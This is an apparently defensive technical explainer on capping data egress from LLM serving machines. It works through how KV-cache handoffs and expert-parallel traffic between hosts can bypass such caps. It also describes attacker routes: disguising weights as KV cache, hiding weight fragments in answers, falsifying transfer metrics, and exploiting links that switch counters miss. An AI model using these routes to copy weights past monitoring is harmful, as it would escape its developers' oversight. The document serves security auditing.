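# Fast links between AI inference servers and the protection of model weights

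## Output caps and the machines that serve a model

An output cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a defined set of computers in a given time. AI developers can apply one to the machines that run a large language model. Those machines hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (TB, a thousand gigabytes) or more, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. A cap can therefore leave room for the answers and still make the weights slow to steal.

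Serving a large model takes many machines, and they exchange far more data with one another than they send to users. Whether an output cap protects the weights depends on which of those machines are behind it and which links bypass it.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. When a user submits a 10,000-token contract and asks for a summary, the request first reaches an API server, which checks the account and passes the request to the machines that run the model. Each of these machines, called a host, is a server with ordinary processors, network adapters and usually several accelerators, which are the GPUs or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic. One accelerator's memory holds tens to a few hundred gigabytes, so a 1 TB model has to span several accelerators, and often several hosts.

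The work then has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all 10,000 prompt tokens at once. A typical model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key vector and a value vector. The keys determine how much each earlier token counts when the model computes a later one, and the values supply the content that the model mixes in. Neither changes as the text grows, so the host keeps them in memory in what is called the KV cache.

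In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the accelerators read the weights and the KV cache, compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and pick one entry. They add the new token's keys and values to the cache and move on to the next token. A summary of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds, and without the cache each round would repeat the work on the whole contract. The API server sends the text to the user, often as the model generates it.

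Prefill can process many tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed limits it, while decode is limited by memory speed because it has to load the KV cache from memory again for every token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts prefill throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of decode. Because the two phases strain the hardware differently, many operators run them on separate machines, which is called disaggregated serving. The prefill machine must then send its KV cache, which is vastly larger than the text it came from, to a decode machine before the answer can continue.

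Ordinary networking slows such transfers because the operating system at each end spends time handling the data. Large serving systems commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead. Software on each host first sets which regions of its memory the other host may use. The network adapters then read and write those regions directly, without involving the operating system in each transfer. This makes RDMA fast, but it also means that a monitor inside the operating system has no natural place to count or stop the data.

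### The narrow-output premise

At roughly 2 bytes per token, the 500-token summary is about 1 kilobyte, a billionth the size of a 1 TB set of weights. The servers never have to send the contract back out, since the user already has it.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes protecting a model's weights by capping outbound data. The defense relies on the narrow-output premise that serving a model requires far less outbound data than the size of its weights, so an output cap can slow theft without stopping the service.

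The threat is an attacker who has, in Greenblatt's words, "totally compromised" the serving machines and can run any code there and read the weights. Most security measures aim to prevent such a compromise, whereas the cap is meant to work after they have failed, when the attacker still has to get the weights out. The equipment that enforces the cap must therefore be beyond the attacker's reach. Greenblatt thought this feasible because the equipment has so little to do. An operator could split the signal on the outgoing fiber and feed it to several independent counters. In case every counter fails, the operator could also choose a cable that physically cannot carry the weights quickly.

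How narrow the output is depends on how many tokens a model generates over its lifetime. Greenblatt argued that a developer who expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training a better model. Generated tokens should therefore exceed training tokens by a factor of 10 or 100 at most, and may well fall short of them. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, which divides a training budget between model size and data, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). Greenblatt concluded that lifetime output and parameter count might be of similar size, and that the data sent out would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model.

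If a model's lifetime output is smaller than its weights, a full copy can never pass through the cap while the model is in service. If the output is a hundred times larger, an attacker needs only 1% of the traffic, though using even that share unnoticed may be hard. Greenblatt named the ratio of lifetime output to weight size as the main uncertainty in the proposal. He expected it to be higher for cheaper models, which developers train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends and then use heavily. Hidden reasoning lowers the ratio, because a model may generate thousands of tokens before giving a short answer, and those tokens don't have to leave the servers.

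The operator can also shrink the legitimate traffic. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data center holds the strong model and an outer one deals with users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each next token of the answer, and the inner data center uses those predictions to encode the answer in as few bits as possible (a technique called arithmetic coding). A token to which the weaker model assigns a probability near 1 takes almost no bits to send. The outer data center runs the same predictions and recovers the exact text. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate was 0.1 bits per token, against about 16 bits without compression.

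In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security but estimated a chance of about 25% that the cap would cheaply ensure that an attacker must defeat the data center's physical security to get the weights. He gave a chance of about 60% that output limits and compression would be a useful line of defense without so strong a guarantee. In either case, an intruder could still run the model on the hacked machines without removing the weights.

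### Upload limits at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put a version of the idea into practice. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected to eventually make the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

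Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report behind that announcement, describes the control as experimental. It presents the cap as a step toward keeping weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It also reports that limiting outbound traffic had a side benefit, because staff first had to find out how data was leaving. Anyone auditing such a system can expect the same benefit.

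The control has stayed in place since. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 puts it first among ten notable measures and gives the size of the weights as "multi-terabyte". The report claims only that the control makes large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. It also says that the program does not undertake to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of unknown software flaws. Those are also the attackers most likely to gain the total control that Greenblatt had in mind.

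The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) states that bandwidth limits were still among the ten listed controls that month, and that the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A default block closes unapproved routes, but the approved ones, including the route that carries answers to users, still need a cap. Anthropic's descriptions of its bandwidth controls give no rate and do not specify which links between serving machines the controls cover.

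### Token volume and the speed of theft

The data a large provider legitimately sends out each day is no longer small compared with the size of a model. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, use the example of a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI also generates about 1 TB of tokens a day. OpenAI's API usage suggests a similar figure. The API handled about 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, most of them presumably prompt tokens. If a tenth were output, at 2 bytes each, the output would come to 1.7 TB a day. The one-tenth share is a guess, but the order of magnitude seems right, and usage has probably grown since.

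A single cap high enough for all of a provider's output would let an attacker send out a 1 TB model in about one day. In practice, that output is spread over many data centers, so the cap on any one of them can be much lower than the provider's total.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it, so Rinberg and colleagues classify theft by speed. Fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. Their example is an attacker who has compromised 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, long enough for a response team to notice it and perhaps stop it. Slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

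A cap on total output turns fast theft into intermediate theft, but does little to push it into the slow range when honest traffic is large, because an attacker can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography) and stay within the limit. Rinberg and colleagues propose a check for this. The API server logs the prompt, the answer and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). An isolated server then repeats a random sample of the requests with the same seeds and flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. At that rate, stealing the 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

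The result depends on the threat model of Rinberg and colleagues, which assumes that the API server is the only interface between the serving machine and the outside, and that there are no side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use. The check would never sample traffic that left through a second exit.

### A worked example, and the links it leaves out

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has 1 TB of weights. If the operator caps the serving machines' total output at 100 GB a day, they can send about 50 billion uncompressed tokens a day, and sending out a full copy of the weights would take at least 10 days.

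The 10-day estimate is for an attacker who uses the entire allowance. No user then receives an answer, so somebody will notice quickly. An attacker who keeps to a tenth of the traffic needs 100 days. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut the 10 days to 5. If the operator runs the same model at ten sites, each with its own 100 GB cap, an attacker inside all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in one day. The time needed therefore depends on the sum of the caps on every place that holds a copy.

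This arithmetic assumes that data can leave the serving machines only through one slow link. Spread over a day, 100 GB comes to about 1.2 megabytes per second, less than many home connections. But the machines are also connected to one another by much faster links. A network adapter rated at 400 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in AI clusters, can move 50 GB every second. At that rate, the full terabyte would move between machines in 20 seconds instead of the 10 days it would take under the cap, or about 43,000 times faster.

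Such a connection is an uncapped link, limited only by the speed of its hardware. It does not weaken the cap if both ends are inside the same boundary, because anything an attacker moves between hosts still has to leave through the capped connection. It does create a risk if the far end is outside the boundary, such as a decode machine in another cluster, a shared store of KV caches that other services can read, or a partner company's data center. An attacker who controls the sending host can disguise pieces of the weights as KV cache, collect them at the far end, and send them out through any connection that machine has. The operator cannot simply limit the link to the rate of the cap, because the KV cache of one long prompt can run to gigabytes. A hundred such prompts or fewer would use up an allowance of 100 GB a day.

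## Measuring KV-cache traffic between prefill and decode machines

In disaggregated serving, the link that carries KV caches from prefill machines to decode machines is usually uncapped. An auditor can estimate its legitimate traffic before measuring anything, using the model's dimensions, the length of the prompts and the time the hardware takes to process them.

### Why operators separate the phases

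Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share accelerators. If a 32,000-token prompt arrives while a machine is generating answers for fifty other users, either those answers stall while the machine processes the prompt, or the new user waits. Using separate machines can avoid both delays, and the operator can add prefill or decode hardware as traffic requires.

Two research systems published in 2024 made the case for separating prefill from decode. Splitwise, by Pratyush Patel and colleagues, focused on cost and power, while DistServe, by Yinmin Zhong and colleagues, focused on goodput, the number of requests a system can serve per second while meeting its latency targets. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, put the idea into production with Mooncake, which also pools KV caches across machines for reuse. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers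 at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, Mooncake's approach then spread to the open-source serving engines vLLM and SGLang and to NVIDIA's Dynamo, and separation is now the standard design for large-scale serving.

The gain from separating prefill and decode depends on prompt length. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* reports measurements for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 50-token answers and ten requests at a time. With 8,000-token prompts, separation cut the average gap between output tokens from 28.5 to 16.9 milliseconds and raised output by 22%, but with 1,000-token prompts output did not rise. Lucchesi and Hu (2026), in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, kept the hardware constant at eight H200 GPUs and found that separation produced more output per GPU once many users were active.

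NVIDIA recommends keeping prefill and decode together for prompts under 2,000 tokens. An operator whose prompts are that short has little reason to build a link between prefill and decode machines, and leaving it out means there is one less link to secure.

### The handoff, step by step

vLLM's version of the handoff is public. AWS's *Disaggregated Inference*, a design document for vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips, describes it in detail, and Lucchesi and Hu describe the same procedure on GPUs.

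Each server divides the memory reserved for KV caches into blocks (also called pages), each holding the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens. At start-up, the server registers this memory with NIXL, a transfer library from NVIDIA, so that other hosts can reach it over RDMA. It also builds a list of descriptors, each giving the address, length and device number of one block. The first time a prefill server and a decode server work together, they exchange addresses and block sizes, which every later request between them reuses.

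A request then goes through five steps:

1. A proxy, which needs no accelerators, receives the request and sends it to a prefill server with an instruction to generate a single token.
2. The prefill server processes the prompt and fills blocks of its own memory with the KV cache. It discards the one token, and returns the block numbers and its network address to the proxy.
3. The proxy forwards the request and those details to a decode server, which reserves free blocks of its own and puts the request in a waiting state.
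4. The decode server issues an RDMA read, which copies the cache from the prefill server's accelerator memory into the reserved blocks. When the copy is complete, it notifies the prefill server, which frees its blocks.
5. The decode server generates the whole answer, including the first token, and streams it to the user through the proxy.

In this mode the decode server pulls the cache after prefill has finished. vLLM also has a mode in which the prefill server pushes the cache. In push mode, the proxy contacts both servers at once, and the transfer overlaps with prefill. The two can overlap because a model computes its layers in order, so the first layer's keys and values are ready to send while the accelerators are still working on the second. By the end of prefill, most of the cache has arrived. Pushing shortens the user's wait, but the same number of bytes crosses the link. On a traffic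 graph, pulling appears as a burst after each prefill, while pushing spreads the traffic over the whole prefill.

Both servers hold the model's weights, since each runs the whole model for its own phase. The descriptors give each block's location and length but not its contents, so they would not expose weights disguised as KV cache.

### How large a cache is

Attention, the part of a layer that uses the keys and values, runs as several parallel units called heads. In the original design every head had its own keys and values. Most recent models that keep full attention in every layer use grouped-query attention, in which a group of heads shares one set. Each shared set counts as one KV head, and the number of entries in one of its key or value vectors is the head dimension. The size of the cache is then:

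cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, has 94 layers, 4 KV heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. At the usual 2 bytes per number, each token's keys and values take up 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes, or about 193 kilobytes. A prompt of 32,000 tokens produces a cache of about 6.2 GB. The prompt itself is 64 kilobytes at 2 bytes per token, so the cache is about 96,000 times larger. Without grouping, each of the 64 query heads in a layer would have its own keys and values, and the cache would be nearly 99 GB.

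For an open-weight model, the three dimensions are in the configuration file released with the weights. An auditor also needs to know the number format, because an 8-bit cache is half the size of a 16-bit one. Some operators use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The draft model may have its own cache that also crosses the link. The formula doesn't apply to multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter vector per token.

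Actual traffic can also exceed the calculated figure because the servers transfer whole blocks of tokens. Blocks are often as small as 16 tokens, so rounding up to a full block adds a trivial amount. In Lucchesi and Hu's test of Nemotron Super 120B, however, a block held 4,224 tokens, so a short prompt could require transferring far more data than the formula predicts.

### KV throughput

The link speed an operator needs depends on both the size of each cache and how quickly the prefill machine produces it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* defines KV throughput as the size of the cache for a prompt of a given length, divided by the time prefill takes at that length. This is the rate at which a fully occupied prefill machine produces cache, so it is also the lowest link speed that keeps the machine from waiting for the network.

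Moonshot's researchers measured KV-cache traffic for six open-weight models on a server running SGLang with eight H200 GPUs. The figures are in gigabits per second (Gbps), and 8 Gbps equals one gigabyte per second.

| Model | Layers with full attention | 1K tokens | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | all | 4.94 | 32.87 | 59.93 | 47.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | all | 4.12 | 22.42 | 33.35 | 21.50 |
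| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 in 4 | 4.13 | 6.28 | 8.25 | 7.47 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1 in 6 | 0.82 | 2.85 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Kimi Linear | 1 in 4 | 1.19 | 2.29 | 3.87 | 4.88 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 in 8 | 7.27 | 4.47 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

At 32K tokens, a single server running MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 Gbps of cache, or 7.5 GB per second. The 33 Gbps figure for Qwen3-235B is consistent with the cache formula. A 6.2 GB cache is 49 gigabits, so producing it at that rate implies a prefill time of about 1.5 seconds, which is plausible for this hardware.

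For the two models with full attention in every layer, KV throughput rises with prompt length and then falls. The same calculation for Qwen3-235B gives a prefill time of roughly 0.4 seconds at 1K tokens and 9 seconds at 128K. Short prompts leave much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle, so a prompt eight times longer takes only slightly more time and produces eight times the cache. With very long prompts, comparing every token with every earlier one dominates prefill time, and that work grows with the square of the prompt length while the cache grows linearly. An auditor who tests only with short chat messages or at the model's maximum length will therefore miss the peak.

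### Why hybrid attention lowers the figure

The other four models are hybrids, which use full attention in a minority of layers and a more efficient method in the rest. Some use linear attention, which condenses all the tokens a layer has processed into a state of fixed size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses sliding-window attention, in which a layer attends only to a limited number of recent tokens and can drop the keys and values of older ones. Both methods limit the cache size of the layers that use them.

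Lucchesi and Hu give the dimensions of one such state, in a type of layer called Mamba. The main part has 32 × 64 × 128 numbers of 4 bytes each, or about 1 MB, regardless of prompt length. A full-attention layer of Qwen3-235B stores 2,048 bytes per token, so its KV cache reaches the same size at 512 tokens and is more than 60 times larger at 32,000 tokens.

Moonshot's case study of serving from two sites shows the effect on a whole model, an internal hybrid with one trillion parameters. The model's cache grew from 200 MB at 1K tokens to 2.4 GB at 128K, a 12-fold increase for a prompt 128 times as long. Those sizes fit a fixed state of about 180 MB plus about 17 KB per token, which is less than a tenth of what Qwen3-235B needs per token.

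At 32K tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash had one-thirteenth of the KV throughput of MiniMax-M2.5, and Qwen3.5-397B had a quarter of that of Qwen3-235B. These models differ in more than their attention, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of hybrid layers. For Ring-2.5-1T, which combines hybrid layers with MLA, *Prefill-as-a-Service* attributes a memory reduction of about 4.5-fold to MLA and 8-fold to the hybrid layers, or about 36-fold in total.

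A hybrid model lets an operator install a slower link, which limits what an attacker could do with the link. But a server running MiMo-V2-Flash still produces KV cache at 4.7 Gbps, about 500 times the 1.2 MB per second allowed by an output cap of 100 GB a day.

### From one server to a cluster

An operator usually runs many copies of a model, and the traffic adds up. *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives the minimum outbound bandwidth of a prefill cluster as:

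bandwidth ≈ (N / P) × KV throughput at the average prompt length

N is the number of GPUs in the cluster and P is the number that each copy of the model occupies, so N / P is the number of copies. The average should count only the tokens that the cluster processes. If the cluster already has the cache for the first 30,000 tokens of a 32,000-token prompt, only the remaining 2,000 count.

A cluster of 512 H200 GPUs, with eight GPUs per copy of the model, holds 64 copies. For MiniMax-M2.5 with prompts averaging 32K tokens, the KV-cache traffic is 64 × 59.93 Gbps, or 3.8 terabits per second (Tbps). That is about 480 GB per second, enough to carry a 1 TB model in just over two seconds. The same cluster would need 2.1 Tbps for Qwen3-235B and only about 170 Gbps for Ring-2.5-1T. Since Ring's KV throughput falls as prompts get longer, Moonshot estimates that a data center with 10,000 GPUs could serve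 it with about 1.8 Tbps in total.

The formula gives average traffic and leaves out bursts, so the operator has to install more capacity than the formula gives. One copy of MiniMax-M2.5 uses about 15% of a 400 Gbps adapter, and an attacker could use much of the spare 85% without noticeably delaying any user.

### Serving over a slow link

Throttling the link costs the operator capacity. *Prefill-as-a-Service* includes a simple model of that cost, in which the number of prompts a prefill cluster completes per second is the smaller of two quantities:

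prompts per second = min(copies / prefill time, link bandwidth / cache size)

With 64 copies of Qwen3-235B and 32,000-token prompts, the prefill machines can process about 43 prompts per second. If the operator limits the cluster's outbound link to 100 Gbps, the link can carry the KV caches for about 2 prompts per second, which leaves some 95% of the prefill hardware idle. At the earlier output cap of 100 GB a day, the link could carry the caches for 16 such prompts a day, and each transfer would take about an hour and a half.

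Users would notice well before that point. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a deployment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs, with four prefill instances and one decode instance. Its target was an average time to first token of at most 2.5 seconds. In the Qwen3-235B example, that target would leave about one second after prefill to move the 6.2 GB cache, which takes roughly 50 Gbps for a single prompt. Sending the cache evenly over the whole 2.5 seconds would still take 20 Gbps.

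An NVIDIA guide describes a deployment that lost RDMA and fell back to TCP, the ordinary protocol for network connections. The first token took about 98 seconds to arrive, while NVIDIA puts the normal figure with RDMA at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA measured the 98 seconds on Amazon's cloud, but a table in the same guide lists the 200 to 500 milliseconds as the delay that the transfer adds, and as an expectation based on hardware specifications. In the one measurement with RDMA working properly, separating prefill and decode added only 37 milliseconds for Llama-3.1-8B with an 8,000-token prompt.

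The slow connection moved only about 100 MB per second, compared with the 1 to 2 GB per second that the guide lists as expected for the TCP fallback in a bandwidth test. At 100 MB per second, it could have moved almost 10 GB in 98 seconds. NVIDIA doesn't specify the model or the prompts, but the caches of ten 8,000-token prompts for Llama-3.1-8B would total about that much. A TCP connection of normal speed would move the same data in 5 to 10 seconds.

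That makes the 98 seconds weaker evidence about TCP in general, but it is still useful evidence about throttling. The service was unusable at 100 MB per second, which is 86 times the average rate that a cap of 100 GB a day allows. No single limit on this link can both protect the weights and allow a model like Qwen3-235B to serve long prompts.

### Checking a running system

An auditor can compare the calculated figures with real traffic. vLLM records the size and duration of each transfer, and its *NixlConnector Usage Guide* lists the available metrics. The number of bytes transferred, divided by the number of prompt tokens whose KV cache crossed the link, should be close to the formula's bytes per token. If it is well above that figure after allowing for block size and any draft model, the auditor should find out why.

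The throughput metric in vLLM's periodic log line can be much higher than the link's average load, because vLLM divides the data moved by the time spent on transfers and leaves out the time between them. The guide's sample log shows four transfers averaging 2.25 MB, with a throughput of 1,630 MB per second. If the log covered ten seconds, the link carried an average of only 0.9 MB per second. The auditor can calculate the average load by dividing the total bytes moved by the elapsed time.

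The software metrics also come from machines that the attacker is assumed to control, so the attacker could falsify them. Counters on the network switches are a better source if they cover every path the data can take, and there may be more than one. NVIDIA's guide rules out NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, for transfers between separate containers, and tells operators to use RDMA. But vLLM's guide explains how to send KV caches over NVLink between hosts on NVIDIA's GB-series systems, and counters on the ordinary network would miss that traffic. The TCP fallback creates a similar gap. If someone disables RDMA to test a boundary, the caches may move to the ordinary network, and the only sign in the software may be a line in a log.

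### Two-way transfer

In the usual design, KV caches travel only from prefill to decode. Some traffic still flows the other way, because an RDMA read begins with a request from the decode server, and the two servers also exchange addresses and completion notices. A strictly one-way link would therefore break even the usual design. But the return traffic is small, and an operator could cap it tightly.

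A tight cap on traffic from the decode machines to the prefill machines would stop an attacker there from sending the decode machines' weights to the prefill cluster and out through its connections. It would not protect the weights on the prefill machines, because an attacker could still send them to the decode machines, and traffic in that direction is uncapped.

Conversations with many turns give operators a reason to also send caches from decode servers back to prefill servers. In *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo*, Simpson (2026) describes agent sessions that begin with a large prefill and continue with repeated calls to the model, often with subagents running in parallel. Each call includes the history so far. The decode server still has the cache for that history, including the answers it generated, but in the one-way design the prefill server can't access it and may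 have to compute it again.

vLLM added transfer in both directions in version 0.21.0, released by mid-May 2026. On the first turn, everything works as before, except that the decode server keeps its blocks and tells the proxy where they are. On the next turn, the proxy passes those locations to the prefill server, which reads the old cache from the decode server over RDMA and computes only the new tokens. The decode server then reads the new blocks from the prefill server and generates its answer.

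This can make the return direction busier than the forward one. Suppose a conversation with Qwen3-235B has reached 32,000 tokens and the user adds 500. Unless the prefill server still has some of the history, it pulls 6.2 GB from the decode server and produces only about 0.1 GB of new cache for the decode server. A tight cap on return traffic is then no longer practical.

The gain in speed may persuade many operators. AWS published benchmarks in October 2026 with one prefill and one decode instance. AiSeek's *vLLM Adds Two-Way KV Transfer; TTFT Falls Up to 3.3×* (2026), a news summary of the announcement, gives the largest improvements in time to first token as 1.6-fold for Qwen3-32B and 3.3-fold for GLM-5-FP8. The benefit will depend on how long the conversations are.

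Two-way transfer is off by default in vLLM. When an operator turns it on, decode servers keep the KV-cache blocks for 480 seconds after an answer, and prefill servers recompute anything shorter than 64 tokens instead of fetching it. With reasoning models, many applications delete the hidden reasoning from the history before the next turn, so the stored cache no longer matches the new prompt and reusing it would produce wrong results. vLLM relies on the operator's routing software to detect the mismatch.

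An auditor can check the `bidirectional_kv_xfer` setting on both prefill and decode servers. If it is off, that shows only that uncompromised servers will not send caches back. The network can still carry data in both directions at full speed, and an attacker who controls the servers can change or ignore the setting.

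## Measuring traffic when one model spans several machines

A prefill machine sends KV cache to a decode machine about once per turn of a conversation. When one copy of the model runs on several machines, those machines exchange activations at every layer, for every token. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on. An auditor can estimate this traffic, like KV cache traffic, from a few published dimensions of the model.

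### Tensor parallelism

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both consist mostly of multiplications by large matrices of weights. Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into slices and gives each accelerator one slice. A layer then runs in four steps:

1. Every accelerator starts with the same activations and computes attention with its own slices, which yields a partial result.
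2. The accelerators add up their partial results over the links between them, and each ends up with the full sum. This exchange is an all-reduce.
3. Each accelerator applies its slices of the feed-forward part to that sum, which yields another partial result.
4. A second all-reduce produces the activations for the next layer.

*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), a simulation study of ways to divide up serving, assumes a ring all-reduce, in which the accelerators pass pieces of the result around a circle. Each of t accelerators then sends 2 × (t − 1) / t times the size of the activations. Added up over all the accelerators, the traffic is:

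traffic per token = 2 × (t − 1) × bytes per activation vector × all-reduces per token

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, 61 layers and activation vectors of 7,168 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each vector takes up 14,336 bytes. If an operator used tensor parallelism to split the model over eight accelerators, each token would need 122 all-reduces, two per layer, and generate 2 × 7 × 14,336 × 122 bytes of traffic, or about 24.5 MB. With 16 accelerators, traffic would rise to about 52 MB per token for the same computation, which is one reason to keep tensor parallelism inside a single host or rack.

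### Expert parallelism

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, many small feed-forward networks, the experts, replace the single large one, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators. In each of these layers:

1. The accelerator responsible for a token computes attention. A small router then scores all the experts and picks the best few.
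2. The accelerator sends the token's activations to every accelerator that holds a chosen expert (dispatch).
3. Those accelerators run their experts.
4. They send the results back, and the first accelerator adds them up in a weighted sum (combine).

Any accelerator may need any expert, so dispatch and combine can send data between any two accelerators. Tensor parallelism also suits DeepSeek's models poorly because their compressed KV cache doesn't divide by attention head, so every accelerator would have to keep a full copy.

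### The volume for DeepSeek-V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the first 3 of the 61 layers are ordinary ones. Each of the other 58 has 256 experts, from which the router picks 8 per token, and one shared expert that every token uses. Activations travel to the experts as 8-bit numbers and return as 16-bit numbers. The traffic for one token is therefore:

width × (dispatch bytes + return bytes) × experts per token × expert layers = 7,168 × (1 + 2) × 8 × 58 ≈ 10 MB

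The same token takes about 2 bytes as text, so the internal traffic is 5 million times larger. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind the model, DeepSeek calculates the traffic the same way but counts the shared expert as a ninth destination, which gives 11.2 MB. The scaling factors for the 8-bit numbers add another 1%.

If an operator spreads the experts evenly over four hosts, about a quarter of the 10 MB stays within the host where it began and never crosses the network. When several of a token's experts are on the same host, the sender can also transmit the activations once, and the receiving host can distribute them to those experts. DeepSeek trained the router to choose experts from at most four groups, each of which fits on one host, so a token needs at most four copies instead of eight. If the receiving host also adds up its experts' results before returning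 them, the total falls to about 5 MB.

An auditor should be more cautious about applying that reduction to decode. DeepSeek's online service sends expert traffic directly through the network adapters, and it spreads decode over so many hosts that a token's experts are rarely on the same host.

Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the load on the links. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of SGLang, describes a deployment on 12 hosts with eight H100 GPUs each. Every decode host produced 22,300 tokens per second. vLLM later reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 GPU, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) gives 13,386 per GPU on a newer NVIDIA system. At 10 MB per token, the traffic would be:

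| Deployment | Output tokens per second, per GPU | Expert traffic per GPU | Text per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang on H100 | 2,790 | 28 GB/s | 5.6 KB/s |
| vLLM on H200 | 2,200 | 22 GB/s | 4.4 KB/s |
| SGLang on GB200 NVL72 | 13,386 | 134 GB/s | 27 KB/s |

These are upper estimates, because they include traffic that stays within a host. The GB200 deployment also ran its experts in a 4-bit format, which may have made the dispatch smaller.

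Prefill produces even more traffic. Each prefill host in the H100 deployment processed 52,300 tokens per second, or about 520 GB per second at 10 MB per token. Eight 400 Gbps adapters can carry only 400 GB per second. Even if a quarter of the traffic stayed inside the host, the remaining 390 GB per second would nearly fill the adapters, so removing duplicates matters much more in prefill.

### Links within a rack and between racks

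Both kinds of parallelism can run over either NVLink or the RDMA network. In older NVIDIA servers, NVLink connects the eight GPUs of one host, and all traffic between hosts goes over the RDMA network. The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems extend NVLink to all 72 GPUs in a rack, which has 18 hosts with four GPUs each. A GPU can send 900 GB per second over NVLink, 18 times as much as over a 400 Gbps adapter. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured rate of about 825 GB per second for a single copy between two hosts.

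Other manufacturers sell similar systems. AMD's Helios connects 128 accelerators and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384, while Google's largest TPU pods have up to 9,216 chips, far too many for one rack. An auditor therefore has to find out where the fast network ends, since it may extend beyond a single rack.

Counters on the RDMA switches don't measure NVLink traffic. When an operator moves a model from H100 hosts to an NVL72 rack, expert traffic may therefore disappear from these counters entirely, even while the total volume rises.

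### Why delay matters as much as volume

A layer can't start until the previous layer has received its experts' results. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 dispatch and combine exchanges for each token, one after another, so any delay per exchange is multiplied by 116.

DeepSeek calculated how link speed limits the rate at which a model generates tokens. If each accelerator handles 32 tokens at a time over a 50 GB per second link, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds. Operators usually alternate between two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates, which makes the time per layer at least 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. At NVLink's 900 GB per second, the two exchanges take 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second, a figure DeepSeek describes as purely theoretical.

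The calculation assumes that the network adds no delay. In DeepSeek's tests, a 64-byte message took between 2.8 and 5.6 microseconds to cross the network, depending on the type of network and the number of switches. A device that inspected expert traffic at full bandwidth but held each exchange for 1 millisecond would add 116 milliseconds per token, so a user would receive fewer than 9 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The same 1-millisecond delay would be unnoticeable in a KV-cache handoff, which happens once per turn.

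In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two communication libraries on Amazon's network adapters, with DeepSeek-V3 spread over 64 GPUs. At a batch size of 32, the model generated 32 tokens per second with their new library and 4.9 with an older one. Both runs used the same adapters and model, so the difference came from how quickly each library could start and complete transfers.

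### What one machine holds

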